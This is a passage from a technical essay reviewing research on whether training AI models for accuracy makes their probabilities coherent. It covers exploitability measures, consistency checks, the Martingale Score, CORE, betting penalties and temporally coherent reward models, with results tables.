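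The models received a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and gave probabilities for the next day's return. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, leaving out the impossible and the certain one. Each model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, and a linear program then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a fall of less than one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. At these odds, a bettor who buys contracts that pay a third of a unit on each of the first two events, and sells one on the third, gains 0.011 whatever the return.

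Most of the detailed tests used the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which had looked especially coherent in early trials. Its average exploitability over 100 combinations of stock and date was 0.0021. When Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities in one query, exploitability fell to about the level that rounding alone would produce. So the model can produce coherent probabilities for these events but fails to when it is asked about them one at a time. Random variation explains little of this failure, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions.

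Other changes made the forecasts less coherent. Irrelevant additions, such as a note from the user saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%", raised exploitability up to about tenfold. Adding relevant information (the company's name and a news headline from that day) also increased incoherence significantly. Forecasters ought to use evidence like a headline, but the model seems to take account of it separately for each question. Questions that link two stocks added 0.0024 to exploitability, more than the entire original figure.

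Andrews and Sarkar suggest that rewarding a model one example at a time is part of the cause, because it does not necessarily encourage the model to think through related cases. Their experiments involved no training, so this remains a conjecture. The single-query result supports it only in part, because it shows that a model does better when it is shown the related questions, and it covers only one model and one set of events.

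### Are more accurate models more coherent?

Andrews and Sarkar ran the separate-session test on 15 models, and the more accurate models were generally more coherent. The rank correlation between exploitability and Brier score was 0.91. But exploitability varied far more than Brier score. It ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of almost 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

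Models trained for accuracy remain incoherent partly because the Brier score squares errors. Exploitability is the smallest change that makes a set of forecasts coherent, measured by the forecast that must move furthest. If it is 0.2, at least one of the 14 forecasts must move by at least 0.2. Moving to the nearest coherent set then cuts the total penalty by at least 0.2², or about 0.003 per forecast. If exploitability is 0.002, the guaranteed reduction is about 0.0000003 per forecast. When a model is trained on the Brier score alone, removing the last of its incoherence may therefore reduce the penalty very little.

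The Brier scores also fall in a narrow range because next-day returns are close to unpredictable. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who always gave that curve's frequencies would score about 0.205. All 15 models score near that number, so this task is a poor test of whether much better forecasters would be more coherent. Several of the models may also have trained on data from after the dates they were forecasting. A model that remembered the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent, which would strengthen the correlation.

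Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used real forecasting questions, where accuracy can vary more. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. The answers all became known in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. They built groups of logically related questions from these for ten checks, with 500 groups per check, and asked the model each question separately. They tested eight models, most of them both with and without written reasoning, and excluded any forecaster that did worse than answering 0.5 every time.

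The table shows the correlation across forecasters between the guaranteed profit on a check and the Brier score. A positive number means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
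| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure, based on how far the forecasts depart from what random sampling would produce, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. But the results depend heavily on the check. For negation, the rule behind the rain and dry example, the correlation was positive for one set of questions and negative for the other. The same was true of expected evidence, which requires today's forecast to equal the average of the forecasts one would make after learning the answer to another question.

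These correlations come from only 14 forecasters for the platform questions and 12 for the news questions. With 12 independent points, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, and these points are not independent, because many are the same model prompted in two ways. The correlation of 0.92 is also the highest of 40.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more accurate and more consistent. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 in the bottom row. With so few forecasters, I would not read anything into the difference.

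### Forecasts that change as the model reasons

The martingale property has had its own tests. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured whether a model's starting opinion predicts how it will change its mind while it reasons. They fitted a straight line,

change in belief = M · starting belief + constant,

and called the slope M the Martingale Score. If the property holds, M is zero. A positive M means that high starting beliefs tend to rise, relative to low ones. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on forecasting questions, M was 0.076 per step of reasoning, so the expected change for a belief that starts at 0.9 is 0.06 higher than for one that starts at 0.1. A score of zero does not prove coherence, though. If every belief rose by 0.1, the slope would be zero and every change would be predictable.

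The study tested six models, each with three system prompts, on forecasting questions, opinions from the discussion forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned a belief to each step. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. Random error in GPT-4o's reading of the starting belief would tend to push M below zero, so it probably doesn't explain the positive values.

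In forecasting, setups with a larger M had worse Brier scores. Those with M near zero did slightly better than always answering 0.5, and those with M around 0.04 did worse. He et al. found no such relation for paper acceptance, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

They conclude that reasoning entrenches a model's first opinion and that this harms accuracy. But a positive slope could also come from a model that starts out underconfident and rightly becomes more confident, since its beliefs would also move in a predictable direction. The violation shows that the early and late beliefs are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. In the same data, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average.

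Some statistical models also revise their forecasts when they receive new data. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) tested such models by simulating new data from each model's own forecasts, updating the model on those data, and comparing the average updated forecast with the original. Their incoherence ratio is the squared difference between those two forecasts divided by the variance of the updated forecasts. For the earlier Monday and Tuesday forecasts of rain, the ratio is 0.1² / 0.3², or about 0.11.

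This study contains the clearest exception to the pattern. It compared models on eight data sets, three with numerical outcomes and five with categories. TabPFN, a neural network that reads a table of examples and predicts the missing entries, had the lowest log loss on seven of the eight. But on all five category data sets, its incoherence ratio was at least ten times that of a full Laplace approximation, a standard way to approximate Bayesian updating. The Laplace approximation was nearly coherent but generally less accurate. TabPFN learns by predicting held-out entries in synthetic tables, so it is close to the case the redundancy argument describes, yet accuracy training left it incoherent. Part of the incoherence may come from how its software prepares the data. Refitting the data preparation after each update, rather than leaving it fixed, changed the ratio by up to a factor of six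 with similar log loss.

Another of their experiments illustrates the requirement that a model be able to express the true probabilities. They replaced a model that does exact Bayesian updating with increasingly detailed approximations. The more detailed approximations made more accurate initial forecasts and were less incoherent, because lack of detail limited both accuracy and coherence. When they changed only how the model updated, not its initial forecasts, the less coherent version was sometimes just as accurate after the update.

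Whether such incoherence matters depends on what the model is for. Reason and colleagues used one approximate model to select 100 of its own training examples, one at a time, with a formula that is valid for coherent models. The selected data were worse than randomly chosen data would have been. When they replaced the formula with one that would be equivalent if the model were coherent, the same model did almost as well as exact Bayesian updating. Across eight other models, the ratio tracked how far incoherence distorted the formula, but how much harm a changed choice did depended on the model's accuracy.

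### From a correlation to the effect of training

Suppose three weather models each give a probability of rain and a probability of dry weather for days when the barometer falls, and the true chance of rain is 0.9. The last row shows the effect of moving the weakest model's forecasts to the nearest coherent pair.

| Model | Rain | Dry | Sum minus 1 | Expected Brier penalty above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
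| Strong | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Middling | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.650 |
| Weak, made coherent | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.605 |

Among the three models, the more coherent ones are also more accurate, because the models differ in skill and skill affects both. Making the weak model more coherent than the strong one closes only 7% of the accuracy gap between them. Most of the weak model's error comes from ignoring the barometer, and a coherence term provides no information about it.

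Paleka and colleagues tried a version of this on real forecasts. Their ArbitrageForecaster puts several related questions to GPT-4o-mini and adjusts the answers until they fit together, without any training. Repeating the adjustment made the forecasts steadily more coherent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve the Brier score or coherence on the other checks. Paleka and colleagues describe the runs as preliminary, and training, unlike adjusting answers afterwards, can change how a model arrives at them. Still, if coherence by itself made the better forecasters accurate, the adjustment should have improved accuracy.

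He et al. overstate their evidence when they say they have demonstrated that the link in forecasting is causal. They controlled statistically for the model, prompt and reasoning method, but they never changed the Martingale Score on its own. Telling a model to argue only for its existing belief can both raise the score and worsen the forecast, for example by making the model ignore counterarguments. They propose using the Martingale Score as a training objective and checking whether the Brier score also improves, which would be a much better test.

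We also can't safely infer that a model is coherent because it was trained for accuracy. A model that knows the right answers will give consistent ones without checking them against each other, which can distort measurements of coherence. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) removes this effect by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so that only the fit between a model's choice and its later beliefs counts. On these questions, size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased their logical failures, so two kinds of consistency need not improve together.

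Training can also raise accuracy while reducing coherence. When Dragonevskiy fine-tuned a small model only to answer factual questions, the model became more accurate on new facts, but its probabilities for statements and their negations became less coherent.

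## What do probability-coherence terms add in controlled comparisons?

Training on coherence makes a model's probabilities fit together much better than training on labels alone does, and it sometimes improves calibration. But none of the controlled comparisons clearly shows that it makes a model more accurate than training on labels for the same questions. Coherence training can also make a model's answers uninformative if too little in the objective ties them to the truth.

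### Training on labels can make probabilities less coherent

Dragonevskiy's small model lost coherence as it gained accuracy. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) found the same in decision models, which return one probability for each option of a multiple-choice question instead of writing text. Software uses these probabilities directly, for example by acting when one passes a threshold. The study covers five models from the d3 family, with 0.85 to 26 billion parameters, on questions about images.

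On a question about where a guitar is relative to a dog, the smallest model gave the correct option, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When "upper left or bottom right" was offered as a single option instead, the model gave it only 0.31 and chose "center". Across 3,427 merged options, the smallest model gave the merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than the sum of its members' probabilities. In 31% of cases, it gave the merged option at least 5 points less than the most probable member alone. The average shortfall was about as large on questions the model answered correctly (11.0 points) as on the others (12.2), so wrong answers do not explain it. In the largest model, the average shortfall was 5.4 points.

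The models behave as if they averaged the members' probabilities instead of adding them. Noh and colleagues tried four formulas for predicting a merged option's weight from its members' weights. At every size tested, the sum was the worst and some kind of average was the best.

They measure the violation by comparing the model's probabilities for a question's original answer options with its probabilities when some of those options are combined. They add up the original probabilities in the same groups, find the gap for each group, and halve the sum of the gaps. For example, when asked how many beds an image shows, the smallest model gives "1" a probability of 0.95 and "2" a probability of 0.04. When "1" and "3" are combined into the option "1 or 3", the model gives that option 0.22, "2" 0.74 and "0" 0.04. The gaps are 0.73, 0.70 and 0.04, so the violation is 0.735, or 73.5 points.

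Fine-tuning the smallest model on correct answers raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%, but also raised its average violation from 14.8 to 19.3 points. The labels made the model more confident on each question separately, and it gave a probability close to zero to a merged option that it did not choose.

Better calibration does not fix this either. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single adjustment, cut this error from 5.6 to 1.9 points but cut the violation only from 14.8 to 14.6. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou found the same pattern in language models, using a set of tests called CoherenceBench. The models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and common methods of reducing calibration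 error left such violations unchanged.

### One target for every grouping

Noh and colleagues' training method, CORE, gives all versions of a question a shared target. In each training step, the model answers a question with its original options in two orders, and then in two regrouped forms. A regrouped form can merge two options, split all the options into groups, drop an option, or add one from another question.

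The target for the original options is

target = 0.3 · label + 0.7 · the model's answer before training

where the label gives nearly all its probability to the correct option and spreads 5% evenly over all of them. A merged option's target is the sum of its members' targets. If the question drops an option, the remaining targets grow in proportion until they total 1, and an added option gets a target close to zero. A model that matches every target is therefore coherent on the training questions.

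If the question about beds were a training question, the target for "1" would be 0.95 and the target for "1 or 3" would be 0.96. The model draws 16 answers from its own probabilities, and each answer earns

reward = log(target) − log(the model's probability)

"1 or 3" has a probability of 0.22 and gets a reward of about +1.5, while "2" has a probability of 0.74 and a target of 0.03, and gets about −3.1. Training therefore moves probability from "2" to "1 or 3". The average reward is minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's answer from the target, so its maximum is zero, reached only when the two match.

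The second logarithm is essential. In pilot runs, Noh and colleagues rewarded each answer with log(target) alone. The best strategy under that reward is to put all probability on the option with the largest target, just as a 0/1 reward for accuracy favors always giving the most likely answer. If three options have targets of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the first would get all the probability, but merging the other two creates an option with a target of 0.6, which would get it all instead. In the pilot runs, merged options that did not contain the correct answer ended up with 3.7 to 5.2 times the sum of their members' probabilities, up from 0.66 times before training. Calibration error rose from 5.6 to at least 26 points.

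Rewards that score only the chosen answer did not make the model's probabilities more consistent in this comparison. Noh and colleagues also trained the smallest model with two published methods, ACRE and PA-GRPO, that reward it for choosing correct answers and for choosing the same answer when the options change order. The average distance between its probabilities for differently ordered versions of a question rose from 5.5 points to 10.0 and 10.6, about as much as with plain label training (9.5).

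### How much came from the regrouped questions?

CORE changes both the training questions and the targets. To separate the two effects, Noh and colleagues also trained the baselines on CORE's regrouped questions. The table shows the results for the smallest model, with every measure multiplied by 100. LLM-as-Jev is label training with an added penalty for moving away from the original model's answers. "All questions", calibration error and Brier score all include the regrouped questions.

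| Training | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, original questions | Calibration error | Brier score | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 59.6 | 5.6 | 48.4 | 14.8 |
| Labels, original options | 66.6 | 67.1 | 21.3 | 52.5 | 19.3 |
| LLM-as-Jev, original options | 66.8 | 66.9 | 1.9 | 42.9 | 14.4 |
| Labels, regrouped options | 69.3 | 67.7 | 16.0 | 45.8 | 10.4 |
| LLM-as-Jev, regrouped options | 69.0 | 66.9 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 9.4 |
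| CORE | 67.1 | 64.6 | 1.7 | 42.4 | 5.8 |

CORE lowers the violation by 9.0 points compared with no training. LLM-as-Jev, the best baseline with the same questions, lowers it by 5.4, which leaves 3.6 points for CORE's target. But LLM-as-Jev also uses the original model's answers, so it shares part of what makes that target different. A cleaner comparison changes only CORE's target, building it from labels alone. The violation is then 11.8, so regrouped questions with labels account for 3.0 points of the improvement and the original model's answers for the other 6.0. Depending on the control, the target accounts for between 40% and two thirds of the improvement.

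In the 8.4-billion-parameter model, regrouped questions halved the violation for plain label training, from 14.5 to 7.3, but did not reduce it for LLM-as-Jev, where it went from 11.5 to 12.1. CORE's violation was 4.8.

The labels are coherent across groupings, since "1 or 3" is correct whenever "1" is. With unlimited data, log loss on the regrouped questions would therefore lead to coherent probabilities. But CORE's training run draws 2,400 questions from a set of 2,310, so the model sees each one about once. A label assigns all the probability to the correct option, whereas the original model's answer shows how to divide probability among the other options too. This is probably why using the original model's answer makes such a difference with so little data.

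This result does not depend on reinforcement learning. When Noh and colleagues replaced the sampled reward with ordinary log loss against the same targets, the violation was 5.7. So CORE does not need a separate coherence term with a weight λ. It can be a proper score applied to softened labels that agree with one another, which is very close to the accuracy term that the redundancy argument requires.

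Noh and colleagues chose CORE's settings using the evaluation questions, so its results may look somewhat better than they should. But its advantage in coherence does not depend on the exact label weight, because weights of 0 and 0.5 also gave lower violations than any baseline.

### Accuracy and calibration

CORE's accuracy is 67.1%, compared with 66.8% for the best baseline trained on the original options, a difference well within the uncertainty. Both figures include regrouped questions, which CORE was trained on and that baseline was not. On the original questions alone, CORE is 2.3 points less accurate than that baseline. When LLM-as-Jev is trained on the same regrouped questions, it is more accurate than CORE both overall and on the original questions, and has a better Brier score.

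Much of CORE's shortfall comes from its low weight on the labels. Raising that weight from 0.3 to 0.5 raised accuracy on the original questions from 64.6% to 66.3%, while the violation rose only to 6.4. With no labels at all, the violation was 5.5 and accuracy was 61.1%, up from 59.6% before training. So matching the model's own regrouped answers may have improved accuracy a little, but labels improved it far more.

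The same trade-off appears in the larger models. At 26 billion parameters, label training on regrouped questions had 83.4% accuracy and a violation of 6.3, compared with 81.4% and 4.1 for CORE. CORE improved calibration in the two smallest models, made no significant difference in the next two, and made it slightly worse in the largest, which was already well calibrated. It did not lower accuracy in any of the five compared with the untrained model.

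Whether the extra coherence is worth the lost accuracy depends on how software uses the probabilities. Suppose a program acts when a merged option's probability exceeds 0.5. Before training, the smallest model's answer to the merged question led to a different decision than its answer to the original question for 18.6% of merged options. LLM-as-Jev with regrouped questions reduced this to 8.4% and CORE reduced it to 7.4%, so the target's additional coherence changed about one decision in a hundred.

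The gains in coherence also transferred across data sets better than the gains in accuracy. Noh and colleagues trained the smallest model on a different data set of everyday photographs and tested it on the original benchmarks. CORE cut the violation from 14.8 to 8.3, and label training on the original options cut it to 12.0, but accuracy rose by less than 2 points with either method.

Noh and colleagues also checked whether CORE had made the model coherent simply by making it vaguer. The model's average confidence in its top answer was 63.8%, almost exactly the same as before. Replacing the image with a blank one cut accuracy by about 30 points, so the model was still using the image.

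Training for coherence can still move an answer away from the truth. One test question asks how many televisions hang on a wall, and the correct answer is 0. Before training, the model gave "1" a probability of 0.93 on the original question. On a version with the option "1 or 3", it gave that option only 0.43 and gave "0" 0.35. After training with CORE, the model was coherent, with 0.93 for "1" and 0.94 for "1 or 3", but it gave the correct answer only 0.04.

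### Penalising guaranteed losses

A more direct way to train for coherence is to penalise a model by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against it. Andrews and Sarkar suggest basing a training reward on this profit because a linear program computes it exactly for a whole set of answers, whereas a learned reward model adds its own errors.

Dragonevskiy tried a penalty of this kind on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The bettor can bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in a Russian and an English format. In the first experiment, four control runs trained the model only on factual questions with known answers. Four other runs added the penalty with λ = 1, using the same batches and amount of computing.

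In the control runs, the median exploitability on new pairs of statements and negations was 0.331, which means the sum of the two probabilities was typically off from 1 by twice that amount, or 0.66. The penalty reduced the median to 0.003. But average accuracy on new facts fell from 86% to 79%, and accuracy fell from 95% to 70% on questions that require chaining comparisons, such as whether Ann is taller than Cara if Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cara.

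These averages combine runs with very different outcomes. Two of the four runs collapsed, and their answers to the chained questions were no better than chance. Another run was about as accurate as the control runs, with an exploitability of only 0.006. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, every probability was 0.5. In the other, the model gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. The bettor can't profit from either form, because its profit does not depend on which statements are true. The loss included labelled facts but no calibration term for the statements in the bets.

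The second experiment added a Brier score on the statements in the bets wherever the truth was known, with a label of 1 for a true statement and 0 for its negation. Dragonevskiy also reduced λ to 0.3 in the ten main runs, saved a version of the model every 200 steps, and kept the one with the best accuracy and coherence on separate validation questions. Eight of the ten runs met the stability criterion, and one of the other two missed it by a percentage point.

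The lower λ was not essential to the repair, since four runs with λ = 1 and the Brier score did just as well on average. Choosing the best saved version of each run may also have helped, because it can return a run to a point before it collapsed, and the first experiment had no such step. The calibration term probably prevented most of the collapses, but these runs do not isolate its effect.

### The penalty or the extra labels?

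The calibration term also supplied labels that the control runs lacked. Dragonevskiy therefore ran an ablation that kept this term and removed the bettor. The table compares the results on new statements.

| Training | Exploitability on negations (median) | Profit across formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
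| Facts, calibration term and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

On negations, the calibration term alone cut exploitability by a factor of about 2.4. This is expected because the Brier score for a statement and its negation already contains a penalty on their sum. At the ideal optimum, the bettor would therefore add nothing for labelled pairs, but in these training runs it cut the remaining exploitability by another factor of about 80. The bettor also covered pairs about fictional characters, which have no true answer to use as a label.

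Across formats, the calibration term gave no improvement, and the whole gain came from the bettor. Dragonevskiy's two-author theorem concerns this kind of incoherence, and the coherence term was clearly not redundant here.

Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with both terms and 83.2% in the control runs. The difference is about half the standard deviation between runs, and the control runs also lacked the calibration term's labels, so it is not evidence that coherence improved accuracy. Accuracy on the chained questions was slightly lower with both terms (91.4%) than in the control runs (94.0%). Dragonevskiy reports no Brier score or calibration error for the trained models, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

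Some of the coherence carried over to relations that the bettor never used. For example, a model that believes Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cara should also believe that Ann is taller than Cara. Training on facts alone raised exploitability on such triples from 0.004 to 0.020, while adding the calibration term and the bettor lowered it to 0.0015. In a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, training against the bettor also reduced exploitability on a new phrasing of negation, to 0.005 compared with 0.126 in the control runs. With the phrasing used in training, the model trained against the bettor had exploitability close to zero.

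The bettor can also work without being told which bets are valid. In another experiment, a small neural network divided its stake between genuine bets and decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. It saw only the model's probabilities and surface features of the text, but learned to put 75% of its stake on genuine bets, up from about 50%. Training against this network made the model about as coherent as training against the exact bettor. This task is easier than finding related statements in ordinary text, because the network's choices already included the genuine bets.

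Matta and colleagues make a similar comparison between a proper score and a betting penalty. Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation (RLE), their method, penalises guaranteed losses on four kinds of related questions. According to their abstract, RLE produced more coherent confidence than fine-tuning on the Brier score, both on data like the training data and on other data. The gain on other data matters more, because RLE trains directly on violations of coherence. But the abstract doesn't give the size of either gain or claim any improvement in accuracy or calibration. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), by the same three researchers, reports the same problems with existing models in its abstract but doesn't mention RLE there. The RLE result agrees with Dragonevskiy's ablation, but it is too thinly documented to be strong evidence.

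### Near-certain answers at 7 billion parameters

Dragonevskiy then used the same settings on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Exploitability on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, and the profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed, with only 51% accuracy on new facts. Halving λ prevented this in two further runs, as did raising the weight of the calibration term in two others. The right balance between the terms seems to change with model size, but there were too few runs to say more.

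Low exploitability is also harder to interpret in this model, even before training. Dragonevskiy scored each probability on a scale from 0 (a probability of 0.5) to 1 (a probability of 0 or 1). Almost all of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's probabilities scored close to 1. On every type of bet, at least nine in ten scored 0.70 or more, meaning they were below about 0.05 or above about 0.95.

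As in the collapsed runs, a bettor can win nothing from extreme answers that agree with one another. Certainty is reasonable when a model knows the answer, but many of these statements were about fictional characters, and the model had no basis for certainty. SmolLM3 was much more certain about real facts than about fictional ones, so not every model has this problem. For the larger Qwen models, the near-zero exploitability in Dragonevskiy's first measurements partly reflects overconfidence. A coherence term cannot correct these overconfident answers because they already satisfy it.

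### Training on a model's own later answers

One training experiment with language models has studied coherence over time. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice question many times in a row and showed them each answer before they gave the next. The model learns nothing new about the question, so by the martingale property its probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. In Llama-3.1-8B they did drift, mainly over the first five answers, and then settled.

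Suppose the model gives option B a probability of 0.5 in its first answer and 0.7, on average, in its sixth. Reason and colleagues show that if someone accepts both numbers as fair prices, a bettor can be certain of winning up to D/(1 + D) of that person's wealth, where D is the total variation distance between the earlier prediction and the average later one. If there are only two options, D is 0.2 in this example, so the bettor can win up to one sixth of that person's wealth.

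Kim and colleagues remove the drift with a self-consistency loss. They simulate several sequences of answers, average the model's probabilities at a later point, and train the earlier probabilities to match that average using log loss. The average stays fixed, so training moves the 0.5 in the example towards 0.7. The loss uses no labels, so it cannot measure whether 0.7 is closer to the truth.

Training on questions from CSQA, a test of common sense, greatly reduced drift on CSQA and on two other tests. The table compares three ways of getting probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B. "Seeded" means the prompt includes five answers the model gave when asked normally. Lower is better for both scores.

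| Test | Brier, direct question | Brier, seeded | Brier, seeded and trained | Log loss, direct question | Log loss, seeded | Log loss, seeded and trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 0.563 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 5.49 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.298 | 0.328 | 0.287 | 2.45 | 0.76 | 1.28 |
| CSQA | 0.345 | 0.432 | 0.330 | 3.04 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Accuracy hardly changed, going from 61.2%, 80.5% and 78.0% on the three tests with a direct question to 62.2%, 80.5% and 77.0% after seeding and training. Log loss fell sharply because the model became less confident in its wrong answers, but seeding alone produced most of the drop. On two of the three tests, the seeded model had a lower log loss before training than after it. However, training clearly improved the Brier score over seeding alone on AI2-ARC and CSQA.

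These differences are hard to attribute to the loss, because Kim and colleagues used the frequencies of answers in a long sequence for the untrained model but the probabilities of the next answer for the trained one. They also did not train a model on labelled answers for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that a coherence loss can remove drift without lowering accuracy, but not whether training for accuracy would have made the coherence loss redundant. They also point out that less drift did not always mean better calibration.

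### Coherence without training

Some incoherence can be removed after the model answers, so a training term can also be compared with that kind of correction. In Noh and colleagues' test, software can give the model the original question and add up the probabilities of the options in each group. With a single query, this reduced the smallest model's violation from 14.8 to 2.5, lower than CORE's 5.8, and raised its accuracy over all questions from 60.8% to 63.2%. It works only if the software has a list of the options that a merged option contains, which it would not have for an option such as "left half".

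Dragonevskiy tried a more general correction, moving the untrained model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set. On pairs of statements and negations, accuracy rose from 53% to 61%. On pairs of paraphrases, it fell from 50% to 47%. In the vision models, the answer to the original question was more reliable, so the software could keep it and discard the other, but the general correction has no similar basis for choosing between answers.

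## How are consistency terms built into reward models that return a score?

A reward model scores each response, and another model then trains towards high scores or uses them to choose its answer. Giving each response to a prompt a single score already guarantees some coherence, because the reward model cannot then rank A above B, B above C and C above A. But the usual loss places no constraint on the scores of unfinished responses and very little on those of rewordings, so most consistency terms target one of these two gaps. The added terms clearly improve those scores, but they improve the ranking of complete responses much less reliably.

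### One score per response makes preferences transitive

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the probability that a person picks response A over response B depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Suppose A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0. The model then gives A a 0.73 chance of beating B and B the same chance of beating C, so it has to give A a 0.88 chance of beating C. The odds of A beating C (7.4 to 1) are the product of the odds for the other two pairs (2.7 to 1 each). The chances of A beating B and of B beating A also add up to 1, whichever response we list first.

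A penalty on cycles would therefore be zero whatever the model's parameters are, so it would have no gradient and could not change the trained model. This is a stronger result than the redundancy argument for probabilities, which holds only at the optimum. Judges that read two responses together and write a verdict can still produce cycles.

The guarantee can reduce accuracy if people's preferences are cyclic. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A model that gives each option a single score has its lowest loss, 0.693 per comparison, when it rates all three equally. A model that could predict a 60% probability for each of these preferences would have a loss of 0.673.

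The loss leaves other relations between scores unconstrained. It depends only on the difference between the scores of two complete responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt doesn't change it. Nothing ties a response's score to the score of its paraphrase unless people have judged both. The loss also doesn't depend on the score the model would give halfway through a response.

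### Making unfinished responses predict the final score

A reward model usually processes a response from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score after each one. Standard training uses only the last score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) proposes temporally coherent reward modelling, which also trains each earlier score to match the average final score of the responses that could follow. This is the martingale property again, applied to scores instead of forecasts.

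Two terms enforce it. If r_k is the score after token k and r_K is the final score, they are

L_lookahead = Σ (r_k − sg[r_K])²

L_smoothness = Σ (r_{k−1} − sg[r_k])²

where each sum runs over the tokens of a response. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that training treats the number in brackets as a fixed target. The full objective adds both terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, with weights of 0.01 for lookahead and 0.1 for smoothness.

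The lookahead term is a squared gap, like the Brier score, so it is also lowest when the score for an opening equals the average of the final scores. If 60% of the training responses with a certain opening end with a score of 2 and the other 40% end with −1, the best score for the opening is 0.8. The smoothness term reaches the same value one token at a time, because each score is trained toward the average of the scores at the next token, just as Monday's best forecast was the average of Tuesday's.

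Without the stop-gradient, the model could also lower the penalty by moving the final scores of 2 and −1 closer together. Giving every response the same score would reduce both terms to zero, which is the trivial solution of any pure coherence term. Detaching the target makes the two terms push only the earlier scores towards the later ones. It also corrects the smoothness term. Nikulkov shows that without detaching the target, each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one.

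With a detached target, the lookahead term works much like an accuracy term whose label is the model's own final score. Reinforcement learning uses similar losses to train value models, which predict the eventual reward from an unfinished attempt. The average final score for an unfinished response depends on how such responses tend to continue, so it can change when a different model writes them.

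### Better scores halfway, similar scores at the end

Nikulkov trained models of several sizes on 90% of a set of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. Middle accuracy is how often a model picks the preferred response after reading only the first half of both responses.

| Base model | Final accuracy, standard | Final accuracy, coherent | Middle accuracy, standard | Middle accuracy, coherent |
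|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

The abstract describes an improvement from 50% to 88.9%, but the model that reached 88.9% started at 60.1%. Middle accuracy still rose in all seven models, by between 5 and 34 points. Final accuracy hardly changed, and most of the differences could be chance, because with about 8,000 test pairs each final accuracy has a sampling error of roughly 0.3 points.

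The redundancy argument predicts this pattern, because it applies only to questions that the accuracy term scores, and the Bradley-Terry loss never scores half a response. But the experiment does not show that a coherence term is needed to fill this gap. Nikulkov does not include the obvious control of applying the Bradley-Terry loss to shortened responses with the labels of the full ones. ImplicitPRM, which uses neither term and derives rewards from a language model's token probabilities, had middle accuracies of 74% to 80%. These were higher than the coherent model's at three of the seven sizes, though ImplicitPRM's final accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the standard model's.

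The earlier scores are also only approximate averages. High scores tend to rise further, the same direction of error that He and colleagues found in language models' reasoning.

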